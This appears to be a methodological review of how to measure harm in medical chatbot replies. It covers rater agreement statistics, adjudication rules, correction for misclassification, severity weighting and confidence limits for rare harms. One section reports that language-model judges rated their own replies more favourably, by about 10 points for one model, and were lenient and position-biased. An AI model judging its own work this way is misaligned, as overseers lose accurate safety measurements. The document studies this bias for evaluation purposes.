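Raters need separate questions about the severity and likelihood of harm, because harm can be likely but mild, or unlikely but severe. For example, one reply might recommend a useless cream for a rash, leaving half the patients who follow it itching for a few more days. Another might tell people with a certain kind of chest pain to rest at home, when one in a hundred of them is having a heart attack. The two replies could get the same score on a single harm scale.

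Raters may not distinguish severity from likelihood, however, even when asked about each. Jafari's psychiatrists scored the two separately, but the scores had a correlation of 0.914, so they were nearly interchangeable. It may help to ask more concretely for the worst outcome the reply could plausibly lead to, and then how many of 100 patients who followed it would suffer that outcome. Raters also need a reminder to consider what the reply leaves out, since a missing warning can do as much damage as wrong advice.

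### Ask about harm before preference

Researchers should ask for the harm rating before the overall preference, because liking a reply can raise a rater's other scores for it, which psychologists call a halo effect. This may explain the toothpick case in the Ayers study, where the less accurate reply scored higher on quality. Raters also differ in how strongly their scores correlate. In Jafari's study, the correlation between scores for empathy and for setting out the chatbot's limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another.

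It is better to ask raters about harm before asking which reply they prefer, because a rater who has already chosen a reply would have to contradict that choice to say it could put the patient in hospital. The study can show each reply alone, have the rater record any harm with a reason, and save that answer before asking for a preference. But raters who have just looked for dangers may then favour the more cautious reply. This advice is based on how people make judgments, not on a trial comparing the two orders. A study could check the effect by having a random half of its raters answer in the reverse order.

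### How much raters agree

Percent agreement is the share of replies on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can look high by chance. If two raters each mark a random 95% of replies as safe, they will agree on about 90% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The table shows two invented studies in which two raters check 100 replies for harm. Statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of replies marked harmful, averaged across the two raters.

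| | Harm is common | Harm is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 45 | 0 |
| Both raters say safe | 45 | 90 |
| Only one rater says harmful (5 replies each) | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls to about zero when harm is rare because chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. The raters in the right-hand column flagged ten replies between them but never the same one, which is a serious problem in a safety study. Researchers often treat the low kappa as a flaw in the statistic and report AC1 instead, but an AC1 of 0.89 does not show this problem. A paper should print the counts in the first three rows so that readers can see it.

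A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement, not just a skewed set of answers. Won and colleagues report a kappa near zero and attribute it partly to skew. But their AC1, which is much less sensitive to skew, was only 0.06 across all cases, so the physicians did disagree.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 1, 5 and 4. The raters differ by a point on every reply, but both separate the two bad replies from the two good ones, and the ICC is 0.84. Now suppose one rater gives 4, 5, 5 and 4, and the other gives 5, 4, 5 and 4. They agree more closely than before, with identical scores on two replies and a one-point difference on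 the other two, but the ICC is 0 because all four replies are good and differ little in quality.

A low intraclass correlation (ICC) can mean that raters have different standards or that the replies are about equally good. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about care after childbirth, is probably an example of the second. Its three trained experts agreed poorly on correctness and safety, but they gave high scores to nearly all the answers to standard questions. The single-rater agreement of 0.087 on accuracy in Guo's diabetes study is harder to explain this way, because the chatbot's and the specialists' average scores were more than half a point apart.

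In Jafari's study, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.27 over all scores. Averaging several raters gives a more reliable score. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.269 and three raters, this gives 0.52, which matches the paper's figure. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability, would take nine psychiatrists per reply. Adding raters would make the average more stable, but a 4 and a 2 would still average to 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave.

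### Three clinicians per conversation

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of chatbots with teenagers, used 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers. A language model checked the replies against 22 safety criteria. The overall failure rate was 43.3%, falling to 24.9% when the chatbots were told that the user was a teenager and to put safety first. The value of these scores depends on how well the language model's judgments match those of clinicians.

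To recruit clinicians, the researchers received more than 100 applications, interviewed 19 people and hired seven after a paid trial. Five others joined through earlier research. Ten clinicians then rated 30 conversations in two rounds, without knowing which chatbot had replied or what their colleagues thought. Three clinicians rated each conversation, marking each criterion as met, partly met, missed or not applicable.

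At least two of the three clinicians gave the same answer for 612 of 658 combinations of conversation and criterion, and all three gave different answers for the other 46. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, was 0.55, which means the clinicians disagreed about 45% as much as chance would predict. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on ratings. The two rounds of calibration reduced disagreement but didn't eliminate it. One remaining dispute was over how actively a chatbot should ask about danger when its questions might give the teenager new worries. Mock and colleagues attribute such disputes to differences in values and priorities, which more practice is unlikely to remove.

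### Settling disagreement

A majority vote is simple and doesn't let a forceful colleague dominate, but it overrules a rater who is the only one of three to notice a wrong dose. In a discussion, that rater can point to the dose and the others can look it up, but junior raters may defer to a senior one. Having two raters judge every reply and a third judge only the disputed ones saves money, though the third rater's standards then decide every dispute.

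The best way to handle a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If someone misread the reply, a short discussion should correct the verdict. If the raters hold different views of good care, no procedure will find the right answer, and the paper should report how the votes split. In either case, researchers should keep the verdicts from before the discussion, because when the share of chatbot replies rated worse than the clinician's is low, a few mistaken verdicts can noticeably change it.

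Deleting disputed cases is the most dangerous way to handle them in a safety study, because they are unlikely to be typical. Rutunda and colleagues dropped 18 disputed questions, but these were only about 3% of their total, so the deletion probably changed little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because a reply that splits the vote counts as borderline. In Jafari's study, which doesn't have this problem, psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

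In a hypothetical study, raters check 200 replies and agree on 170, four of which they call harmful. They split on the other 30, ten of which a larger panel would have called harmful. Deleting the 30 disputed replies would leave those ten out of the count of harmful replies.

| | Harmful | Replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies, with disputes settled by the larger panel | 14 | 200 | 7.0% |
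| Disputed replies deleted | 4 | 170 | 2.4% |

Deleting the replies that judges disagreed on also removes ten of the 14 harmful ones. The published agreement would then be perfect, so a reader might trust the resulting harm rate of 2.4% more than the original 7.0%.

### Models as raters

Clinician ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have language models rate replies instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this practice, found that the models often judge more than whether an answer is correct. How well they judge depends on the task.

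Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested how models respond when information is missing, which matters for safety. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would point out the gap, ask about it or express suitable uncertainty rather than answer as if nothing were missing. The same four models then judged the replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, judged a sample of 50 replies without seeing which model had written each one or how the models had judged it.

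| Judge | Replies credited with appropriate uncertainty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four models were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The two clinicians were 18 points apart, so the choice of clinician mattered about as much as the choice of model. The deletions were also crude, leaving 24 of the 33 different messages behind the sample cut off in the middle of a word and 14 still answerable. This doesn't seem to explain the models' leniency, which was greater for the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing.

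Adding more model judges didn't solve the problem. All four models credited the same 31 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. Different models can be prone to the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A model should also not be the only judge of its own replies. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it found that 14% ignored the missing information, which ranked it second among the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which ranked it third. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After allowing for that, it still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, although 50 conversations are too few to be sure of the effect for one model.

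*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five model judges with six clinicians on questions from Rwandan community health workers, the setting of Rutunda's study. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and combining models into "juries" added one more criterion. GPT-5 consistently scored too harshly and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently, so the choice of judge could raise or lower every score in a study. The judges also did substantially worse in Kinyarwanda, the language most Rwandans speak, than in English. These models have all been succeeded by newer ones, but a newer judge would need the same check in the language patients use.

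Other results are more favourable to model judges. *IatroBench* (2026) measures the harm caused by what replies leave out. Its main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave exactly the same harm rating as a physician for 69 of 100 replies, and a second physician matched the first just as often. On that task, the model was about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician. But its ratings differed from the physician's for almost a third of replies, so it was not a reliable judge of any single reply.

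High agreement can also come from easy cases. In *SAFE-Teen*, the chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinicians' majority verdict in 91% of the 612 cases that had one. Most of those cases concerned criteria that didn't apply to the conversation. The published counts imply that a judge that always answered "does not apply" would have matched the majority in at least 81% of cases. The clinicians and the model both rated a reply in only 58 cases, where the alpha was 0.66. That is decent agreement, but 58 cases is a small sample to support the scores of 32,555 conversations.

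Models do best at narrow tasks with a definite answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted information, such as diagnoses, from other models' output. A clinician checked its work and found that at least 95% of what it extracted was correct and that it missed at most 4%. A model judge can therefore screen replies for features such as a drug dose or missing advice on when to seek urgent care. It can also rank the most suspicious replies first for clinicians to review.

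If a model compares two replies, researchers should run each pair in both orders. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a model judge with clinicians, cites earlier findings that model judges are influenced by a reply's position and length and favour their own writing.

Clinicians still need to decide how harmful a reply is, whether it omits something important and whether it is worse than the clinician's reply. They also have to read a random sample of the replies that the model does not flag, to estimate how many dangerous ones it missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, and the model flags 15 of them along with 60 harmless ones. Clinicians who read only those 75 will find 15 dangerous replies and report a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%.

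## Counting replies worse than the clinician's

The same ratings can produce very different rates of worse replies, depending on how researchers define "worse". In the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues, the model scored below all three specialists on 9 of the 50 questions (18%), below their average on 23 (46%) and below the best of the three answers on 31 (62%). Researchers could fairly report any of these figures as how often the model was worse than the experts.

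A worse-than-clinician rate therefore needs an exact definition, preferably written before anyone sees the data. Researchers must decide which clinician reply to compare against, what counts as one observation, how to treat ties, how to combine several raters' verdicts and how serious a fault must be to count.

### Settling the definition

Researchers can count ratings, replies or whole dialogues. In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, specialists flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings of the chatbot's replies, or 0.7%. Three specialists rated each of the 144 replies, so the three flags concern one to three replies, or between 0.7% and 2.1% of them. The replies were about only 12 patients, so one to three of those patients had at least one reply with a major flag.

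The chance that a dialogue contains at least one worse reply rises quickly with its length. If the model's reply is worse than the clinician's at 2% of reply points, and these points are randomly distributed, a dialogue with ten replies has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% chance of containing at least one. The reply point is usually the best unit for comparing a model with a clinician, because their replies can be compared directly there. A study of whole consultations should also report how many dialogues contained a worse reply.

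Ties should stay in the denominator of the loss rate. Suppose a model loses 5 comparisons, wins 15 and ties 80. It loses 5% of all comparisons, but dropping the ties raises the figure to 25%. Dropping ties can also exaggerate the better side's advantage. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* gives an example from a heart-valve trial with 11,348 wins for the treatment, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The ratio of wins to losses is 1.48, but it falls to 1.28 if each side gets half the ties.

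When raters score each reply separately, researchers also have to decide how small a difference must be to count as a tie. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* describes a "threshold of clinical relevance", below which neither side wins. With three raters and a five-point scale, an average difference of 0.33 can mean that only one rater scored the reply lower, by one point, which is a weak reason to record a loss.

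The rule for combining raters' votes matters just as much. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) gave the win to the reply with more votes and recorded a tie if the votes were equal. Under that rule, a model reply loses if one rater calls it worse and two see no difference, but it would not lose if a loss required at least two of the three raters to call it worse.

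A majority vote can also mostly reflect the views of two like-minded raters. In Afrasyab's study, a majority of raters judged that 54% of replies showed appropriate uncertainty, close to the stricter clinician's 52% and far from the more lenient one's 70%. Afrasyab, the third rater, mostly agreed with the stricter clinician, so the more lenient one had little influence on the result.

Two studies used opposite rules to settle disagreements about severity. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* had clinicians label how much harm a set of deliberately wrong recommendations could do, and kept the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. *First, do NOHARM* counted an error as severe only if all three raters said so, and otherwise lowered it one level. If two raters call an error severe and the third calls it moderate, the first rule counts it as severe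 and the second as moderate. The first rule suits a search for dangers, while the second prevents one alarmed rater from inflating the count of severe errors.

The rate of faulty replies can change several times over depending on how serious a fault must be to count. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians called a reply "problematic" for a wide range of faults, including rambling or burying a critical fact at the end. They called it "unsafe" if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of replies were problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of responses. Evaluators rated the concern as major in 2.5% of all responses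 and minor in 5.3%.

Let n be the number of reply points. After the raters' judgments are combined, the model reply is worse than the clinician's at L points, better at W and tied at the rest. H is the number of those L points where the model reply's own harm rating also reaches the chosen threshold.

| Measure | Formula | Example: 100 reply points, 12 worse, 30 better, 58 tied, 3 worse and harmful |
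|---|---|---|
| Worse-than-clinician rate | L ÷ n | 12% |
| Better-than-clinician rate | W ÷ n | 30% |
| Net difference | (W − L) ÷ n | +18 percentage points |
| Worse-and-harmful rate | H ÷ n | 3% |

If 58% of comparisons are ties, a second clinician interchangeable with the first would lose half of the rest, or 21%, so a model that loses 12% is doing well on this measure. The net difference (wins minus losses) is useful for an overall comparison but doesn't show how often the model loses. It is zero whether a model wins 2% of comparisons and loses 2%, or wins 45% and loses 45%.

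### The joint table of an urgent-care study

A joint table counts the cases that received each combination of model score and clinician score. The best published example comes from the urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, which covered visits in June and July 2024. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a structured chat. An AI system used the answers and the medical record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the suggestions.

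Reviewers scored the AI's recommendations and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection counted as inadequate, and failing to send a seemingly urgent case to an emergency department counted as potentially harmful. Across 461 weighted visits, the AI scored worse than the physician in 11.3%, better in 20.8% and the same in 67.9%. Reviewers scored the AI's recommendations as potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful in 4.6%.

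The last two totals favour the AI, but they do not measure how often its recommendation was harmful when the physician's decision was not. That rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the physician's decision was also harmful in every visit where the AI's recommendation was, to 2.8% (about 13 visits), if it was harmful in none of them. The joint table, whose figures are percentages of the weighted visits, gives the actual rate.

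| AI's score | Physician optimal | Physician reasonable | Physician inadequate | Physician potentially harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 58.3 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 77.1 |
| Reasonable | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| Inadequate | 5.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Potentially harmful | **0.5** | **0.1** | **0.3** | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 67.1 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 100 |

The AI's advice was potentially harmful and the physician's was not in 0.9% of visits, or about four (the sum of the three cells in bold). The reverse happened in 2.8% (2.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 13. Both were potentially harmful in another 1.8%, or about eight. If the reviewers were right, following the AI instead of the physician would have removed about three times as many potentially harmful decisions as it added.

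The table also splits the 11.3% of visits in which the AI did worse into 2.7% where its advice was still reasonable, 7.7% where it was inadequate and 0.9% where it was potentially harmful. The advice was therefore potentially harmful in about one in twelve of the visits in which the AI did worse.

The eight visits in which the AI's and the physician's advice were both potentially harmful count as equal scores, so they appear in neither the worse rate nor the worse-and-harmful rate. A paper that reported only those two rates would leave out most of the AI's potentially harmful advice. The physicians might have copied some of their harmful advice from the AI's suggestions, but nobody recorded whether they had read those suggestions.

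These percentages are also averages over reviewers. Two reviewers scored each visit, and a third joined if the first two differed by more than one level on either the AI's or the clinician's advice. The researchers counted each reviewer's pair of scores as a half or a third of a visit. If one of three reviewers considered only the AI's advice harmful, that added a third of a visit to the 0.9%. The "four visits" could therefore be a larger number of visits on which the reviewers disagreed.

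Several features of the study limit what it can show about chatbots:

- The reviewers weren't blinded to the source, because the AI's recommendations and the physicians' notes had different formats.
- The system was not a language model. It combined several machine-learning models with rules based on guidelines, and the reviewers scored its recommendations, not its conversation with the patient.
- It withheld its usual advice in 133 low-confidence cases, and the study excluded them.
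- K Health, the company that developed the system, funded the study and employed the adjudicators who reviewed the cases.

The 133 exclusions are a fifth of the 639 visits with complete records. The system withheld its advice when it put the probability that a patient needed an emergency department in a middle range, so a wrong decision in these visits could easily have been dangerous. If each one counted as a loss for the AI, the share of visits where it did worse than the clinician would rise from 11.3% to roughly 31%. That would be too harsh, since the system did suggest considering an emergency referral, and withholding advice can be the right response to uncertainty. But a chatbot that answers everyone has to handle these patients too, and the 11.3% doesn't include them.

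### When raters make mistakes

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct, but raters miss some faults and mark as worse some replies that a more careful review would clear. When truly worse replies are rare, these wrongly marked replies can make up most of the reported rate.

Suppose the model reply is truly worse at 2% of reply points. Each rater catches 70% of those and wrongly marks 8% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reply points, 20 are truly worse and 980 are not, so one rater produces

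20 × 0.70 = 14 correct marks
980 × 0.08 = 78.4 false marks

The total is 92.4 marks, which gives a reported rate of 9.2% when the true rate is 2%. Only 14 of the 92 marks are correct, so about 85% are false. This happens even though the rater isn't especially careless, because replies that aren't worse outnumber truly worse ones 49 to 1.

Now let three raters judge every reply, with errors that are independent of one another. Under a majority rule, at least two have to mark it. There are three ways for exactly two raters to do so and one way for all three:

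chance of marking a truly worse reply = 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 + 0.70³ = 0.784
chance of marking any other reply = 3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ = 0.018

The reported rate is then 0.02 × 0.784 + 0.98 × 0.018, or about 3.3%. If one mark from any rater is enough, a reply escapes only when all three leave it alone:

chance of marking a truly worse reply = 1 − 0.30³ = 0.973
chance of marking any other reply = 1 − 0.92³ = 0.221

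This gives 0.02 × 0.973 + 0.98 × 0.221, or about 24%. The table adds a fourth rule, which requires all three raters to agree.

| Rule | Truly worse replies marked (of 20) | Other replies marked (of 980) | Reported rate | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 14.0 | 78.4 | 9.2% | 15% |
| At least two of three | 15.7 | 17.8 | 3.3% | 47% |
| Any of three | 19.5 | 216.9 | 23.6% | 8% |
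| All three | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 93% |

The same 1,000 replies can therefore yield a rate from 0.7% to 24%, depending on the rule. The majority rule overestimates the true 2% by about 1.3 percentage points, and the rule that requires all three raters underestimates it by about as much. Slightly more than half of the replies marked by a majority are not truly worse, while the stricter rule misses about 13 of the 20 that are. The any-rater rule greatly overestimates the rate but misses almost none of the truly worse replies, so it works well as a first screen. Researchers can pass the 236 marked replies to a fresh panel, which will see nearly all of the 20 truly worse ones without reading the other 764.

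False marks also make models look more alike than they are. If one model is truly worse than the clinician on 1% of reply points and another on 4%, a single rater with these error rates will mark 8.6% and 10.5% as worse, so a fourfold difference will look small.

The assumed error rates are plausible for clinicians who look for mistakes in medical text. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had two doctors check clinical notes, about half of which contained a planted error. One doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error 80% of the time, and the other 72%. With the assumed rates, a rater who catches 70% of errors and wrongly marks 8% of sound notes would be right about 81% of the time. Raters may do better or worse when comparing two replies, which is a different task.

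Independence is the more doubtful assumption. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested rules for combining raters on 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further tests and 34% of the women without it. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five such radiologists would recall 91% of the women with cancer and 21% of the others. Real groups of five could catch 86% of cancers at the same 34% false-recall rate, or lower that rate to 23% while still catching 76% of cancers. Groups did better than individuals, but by less than independence would predict, presumably because some mammograms mislead most radiologists.

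Raters of chatbot replies can share errors too, for example if they trained at the same hospital and all dislike a certain kind of advice. Suppose half of each rater's false marks in the example above fall on the same replies for all three raters. The majority rule would then give about 6.0% instead of 3.3%. If the raters made exactly the same errors, the majority rule would give 9.2%, the same as a single rater. Differences in skill also reduce the benefit of voting. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy*, a study of spine images, the majority did less well relative to the best single rater as the gaps in skill widened.

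### Correcting the rate

If researchers know how often raters make each kind of mistake, they can work back to the true rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard method, which dates from 1978. Sensitivity is the share of truly worse replies that raters mark, and specificity is the share of other replies that they correctly leave unmarked. The true rate is

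(reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the single rater above, this gives (0.092 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.92 − 1), which is 2% again. But when the rate is low, the corrected figure is very sensitive to the rate of false marks. If the rater wrongly marks 9% of sound replies instead of 8%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of only 0.4%, and if the rater wrongly marks 7%, it implies 3.6%.

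Edwards and colleagues show the same difficulty with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. A study that checks its raters on a few dozen replies would face the same problem.

Scores from model judges need the correction as much as scores from people do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to an imaginary judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. Such a judge would overstate the accuracy of a chatbot that is right half the time, reporting 60%, and understate the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time, reporting 84%.

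Researchers can estimate how often their raters make mistakes by adding test pairs to the study. In some pairs, they add a known fault, such as a wrong dose, to one of two good replies. In others, the two replies say the same thing in slightly different words, so any verdict of "worse" is an error. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the raters look better at finding faults than they are.

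Comparing the model with a second clinician avoids part of the problem. If raters make errors at the same rates for both, the false "worse" marks largely cancel when researchers subtract the second clinician's rate of "worse" marks from the model's. With the error rates above, the reported difference would be 0.62 times the true difference, which is too small but has the right sign. This works only if blinding holds, so that raters can't tell which replies came from the model.

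### A shade of tone or a missed emergency

Even a perfectly measured worse rate counts every loss equally, whether the model reply was a little cold or missed an emergency.

The urgent-care study shows the same spread in severity in real cases. In some visits where the physician did better, the AI had unnecessarily sent young, healthy people with COVID-19 to an emergency department. In another, it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and became breathless when lying flat. The second error is more serious because untreated heart failure can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary trip takes time and money and carries some risk.

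The invented example below compares two models with the same clinician on ten messages. Each model wins three comparisons, ties four and loses three.

| Patient's message | Model A's reply | Model B's reply |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use my new inhaler? | Better | Better |
| Sore throat for two days | Tie | Tie |
| New chest tightness on the stairs, now also at rest | Tie: both say to call an ambulance | **Worse: suggests an antacid and rest** |
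| Itchy rash from a new soap | Worse: correct but curt | Tie |
| What does my cholesterol result mean? | Worse: correct but full of jargon | Tie |
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Tie: both say no | **Worse: says a normal dose is fine** |
| Trouble sleeping before exams | Better | Better |
| Fever in a six-week-old baby | Tie: both say to go to hospital now | Tie: both say to go to hospital now |
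| Constipation on holiday | Worse: forgets to mention drinking enough | Worse: correct but curt |
| Which vaccines do I need for Kenya? | Better | Better |

Both models have a worse rate of 30%, a better rate of 30% and a net difference of zero, so the usual summary figures can't distinguish them. But the models aren't equally safe. Model A's worse replies would leave one patient constipated for a little longer. Model B's could lead to a fatal heart attack and a serious bleed, since ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take the blood thinner warfarin.

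Average harm scores can hide the same difference. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, written by physicians and by two models. Average harm scores were low for all three, but 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records (3.1%), 5 of ChatGPT's (2.0%) and 2 of the physicians' (0.8%) had a high harm score. The serious errors included recommending less intensive nursing for critically ill patients. These were hospital records, not replies to patients, but in either setting a few dangerous texts among hundreds of good ones barely change the average.

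One remedy is for raters to compare replies on potential harm first, then accuracy, and finally clarity and tone, moving to the next criterion only if the replies tie. A dangerous reply could then never beat a safe one by being clearer or friendlier. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* describes this approach for clinical trials, where researchers start with the most important outcome, such as survival. A study that does this would still have to report how many losses each step decided, because a single total would again count a curt reply the same as a missed heart attack.

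Weighting losses by severity has a similar weakness. *First, do NOHARM* gives severe errors more weight than mild ones in its overall score, which is better than treating them alike. But any set of weights treats some number of mild errors as equal to one severe error, and readers may disagree about that number. If the paper reports the counts, they can apply their own weights.

The most useful report therefore gives the number of losses at each level of severity. Researchers can take the levels from the World Health Organization's classification, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Severe harm includes outcomes that need life-saving treatment, shorten life or cause major permanent damage. Model A would have two losses with no expected harm and one with mild harm. Model B would have one with no expected harm, one with severe harm and one with a possible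 death.

Studies should also describe every case in which the model reply could cause severe harm or death, even if it tied with the clinician reply or beat it. Ties should be included because both replies can be harmful. In the urgent-care table, the AI and the physician were both potentially harmful in about eight visits. There will usually be few such cases, and readers can learn more from them than from a more precise rate. Each description should contain the patient's message, both replies, each rater's original harm rating and the outcome the raters feared. A case should be included even if only one rater saw a severe danger.

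Privacy need not prevent this. For *First, do NOHARM*, physicians rewrote real consultations, changing ages, laboratory values and other details that didn't affect the medical question, so that nobody could identify the patients. Researchers can do the same with a severe case, as long as a clinician checks that the rewritten version keeps the facts that made the reply dangerous.

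## How many dialogues are needed, and how certain the rate is

Some studies will find no severe cases, which is more reassuring the more dialogues the raters read. Surgeons faced the same question in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the statistician Hanley's rule that if n patients have had no complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n.

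This "rule of three" takes one line to derive. If severe harm occurs in a share p of all dialogues, the chance of seeing none in n independent dialogues is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If 300 dialogues contain no severe harms, the upper limit on the rate is 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 dialogues without a severe harm. A clinic that answers 50,000 messages a year would have 500 severe harms at a rate of 1% and 50 at 0.1%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples above 30. With 20 dialogues, it gives an upper limit of 15%, slightly more than the exact 13.9%.

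The limit rises with every harm the raters do find:

| Severe harms found | Upper 95% limit, 300 dialogues | Upper 95% limit, 3,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Statistical software may print a higher upper limit for zero harms. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the program leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval, but a rate can't fall below zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. That limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 dialogues. A paper should state the confidence level of its upper limit.

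The rule also works poorly for comparing two sources. Suppose raters find no severe harm in 100 model replies and none in 1,000 clinician replies. The upper limits are 3% and 0.3%, and the tenfold gap comes entirely from the sample sizes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who compare interventions this way can reach incoherent conclusions.

### Three flags in 432 ratings

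In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings of the chatbot's replies, or 0.69%. The textbook interval for a proportion is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which here runs from −0.1% to 1.5%. A negative rate is impossible, and with no flags at all the same formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the researchers knew that the chatbot was perfectly safe. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred items. When the event is rare, even a few hundred are too few.

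An exact interval doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation. It excludes any true rate so low that the chance of three or more flags would be under 2.5%, and any rate so high that the chance of three or fewer would be under 2.5%. For 3 in 432, the interval runs from 0.14% to 2.0%, so the true rate could be as low as a fifth of the observed rate or nearly three times as high. The specialists' replies also drew three flags and have the same interval, but with counts this small, one group's true rate could still be several times the other's.

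Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 432 ratings were independent. They cover 144 chatbot replies about only 12 patients, so each patient accounts for 36 ratings. If one patient's history leads the chatbot to give bad advice, several of its 12 replies about that patient may repeat the mistake, and three raters will read each reply.

### What clustered ratings are worth

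Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation r between two ratings of the same case. When r is 0, one rating does not help predict another, and when r is 1, all ratings of a case are identical, so a second adds no information.

Let m be the number of ratings per case and v the variance of a single rating. If the ratings were independent, the variance of their sum would be mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of ratings, which brings the total to mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). The last factor is the design effect:

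design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r
effective number of ratings = actual number ÷ design effect

In the 2023 forum study, evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 460 of 585 evaluations, or 78.6%. If those evaluations were independent, the standard Wilson interval would be 75.1% to 81.8%. Ayers and colleagues published almost the same interval, 75.0% to 81.8%, which suggests that they didn't allow for the overlap between ratings of the same exchange. They didn't publish r, so the table shows how the interval changes across several values.

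| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective ratings | 95% interval for the 78.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 585 | 75.1–81.8% |
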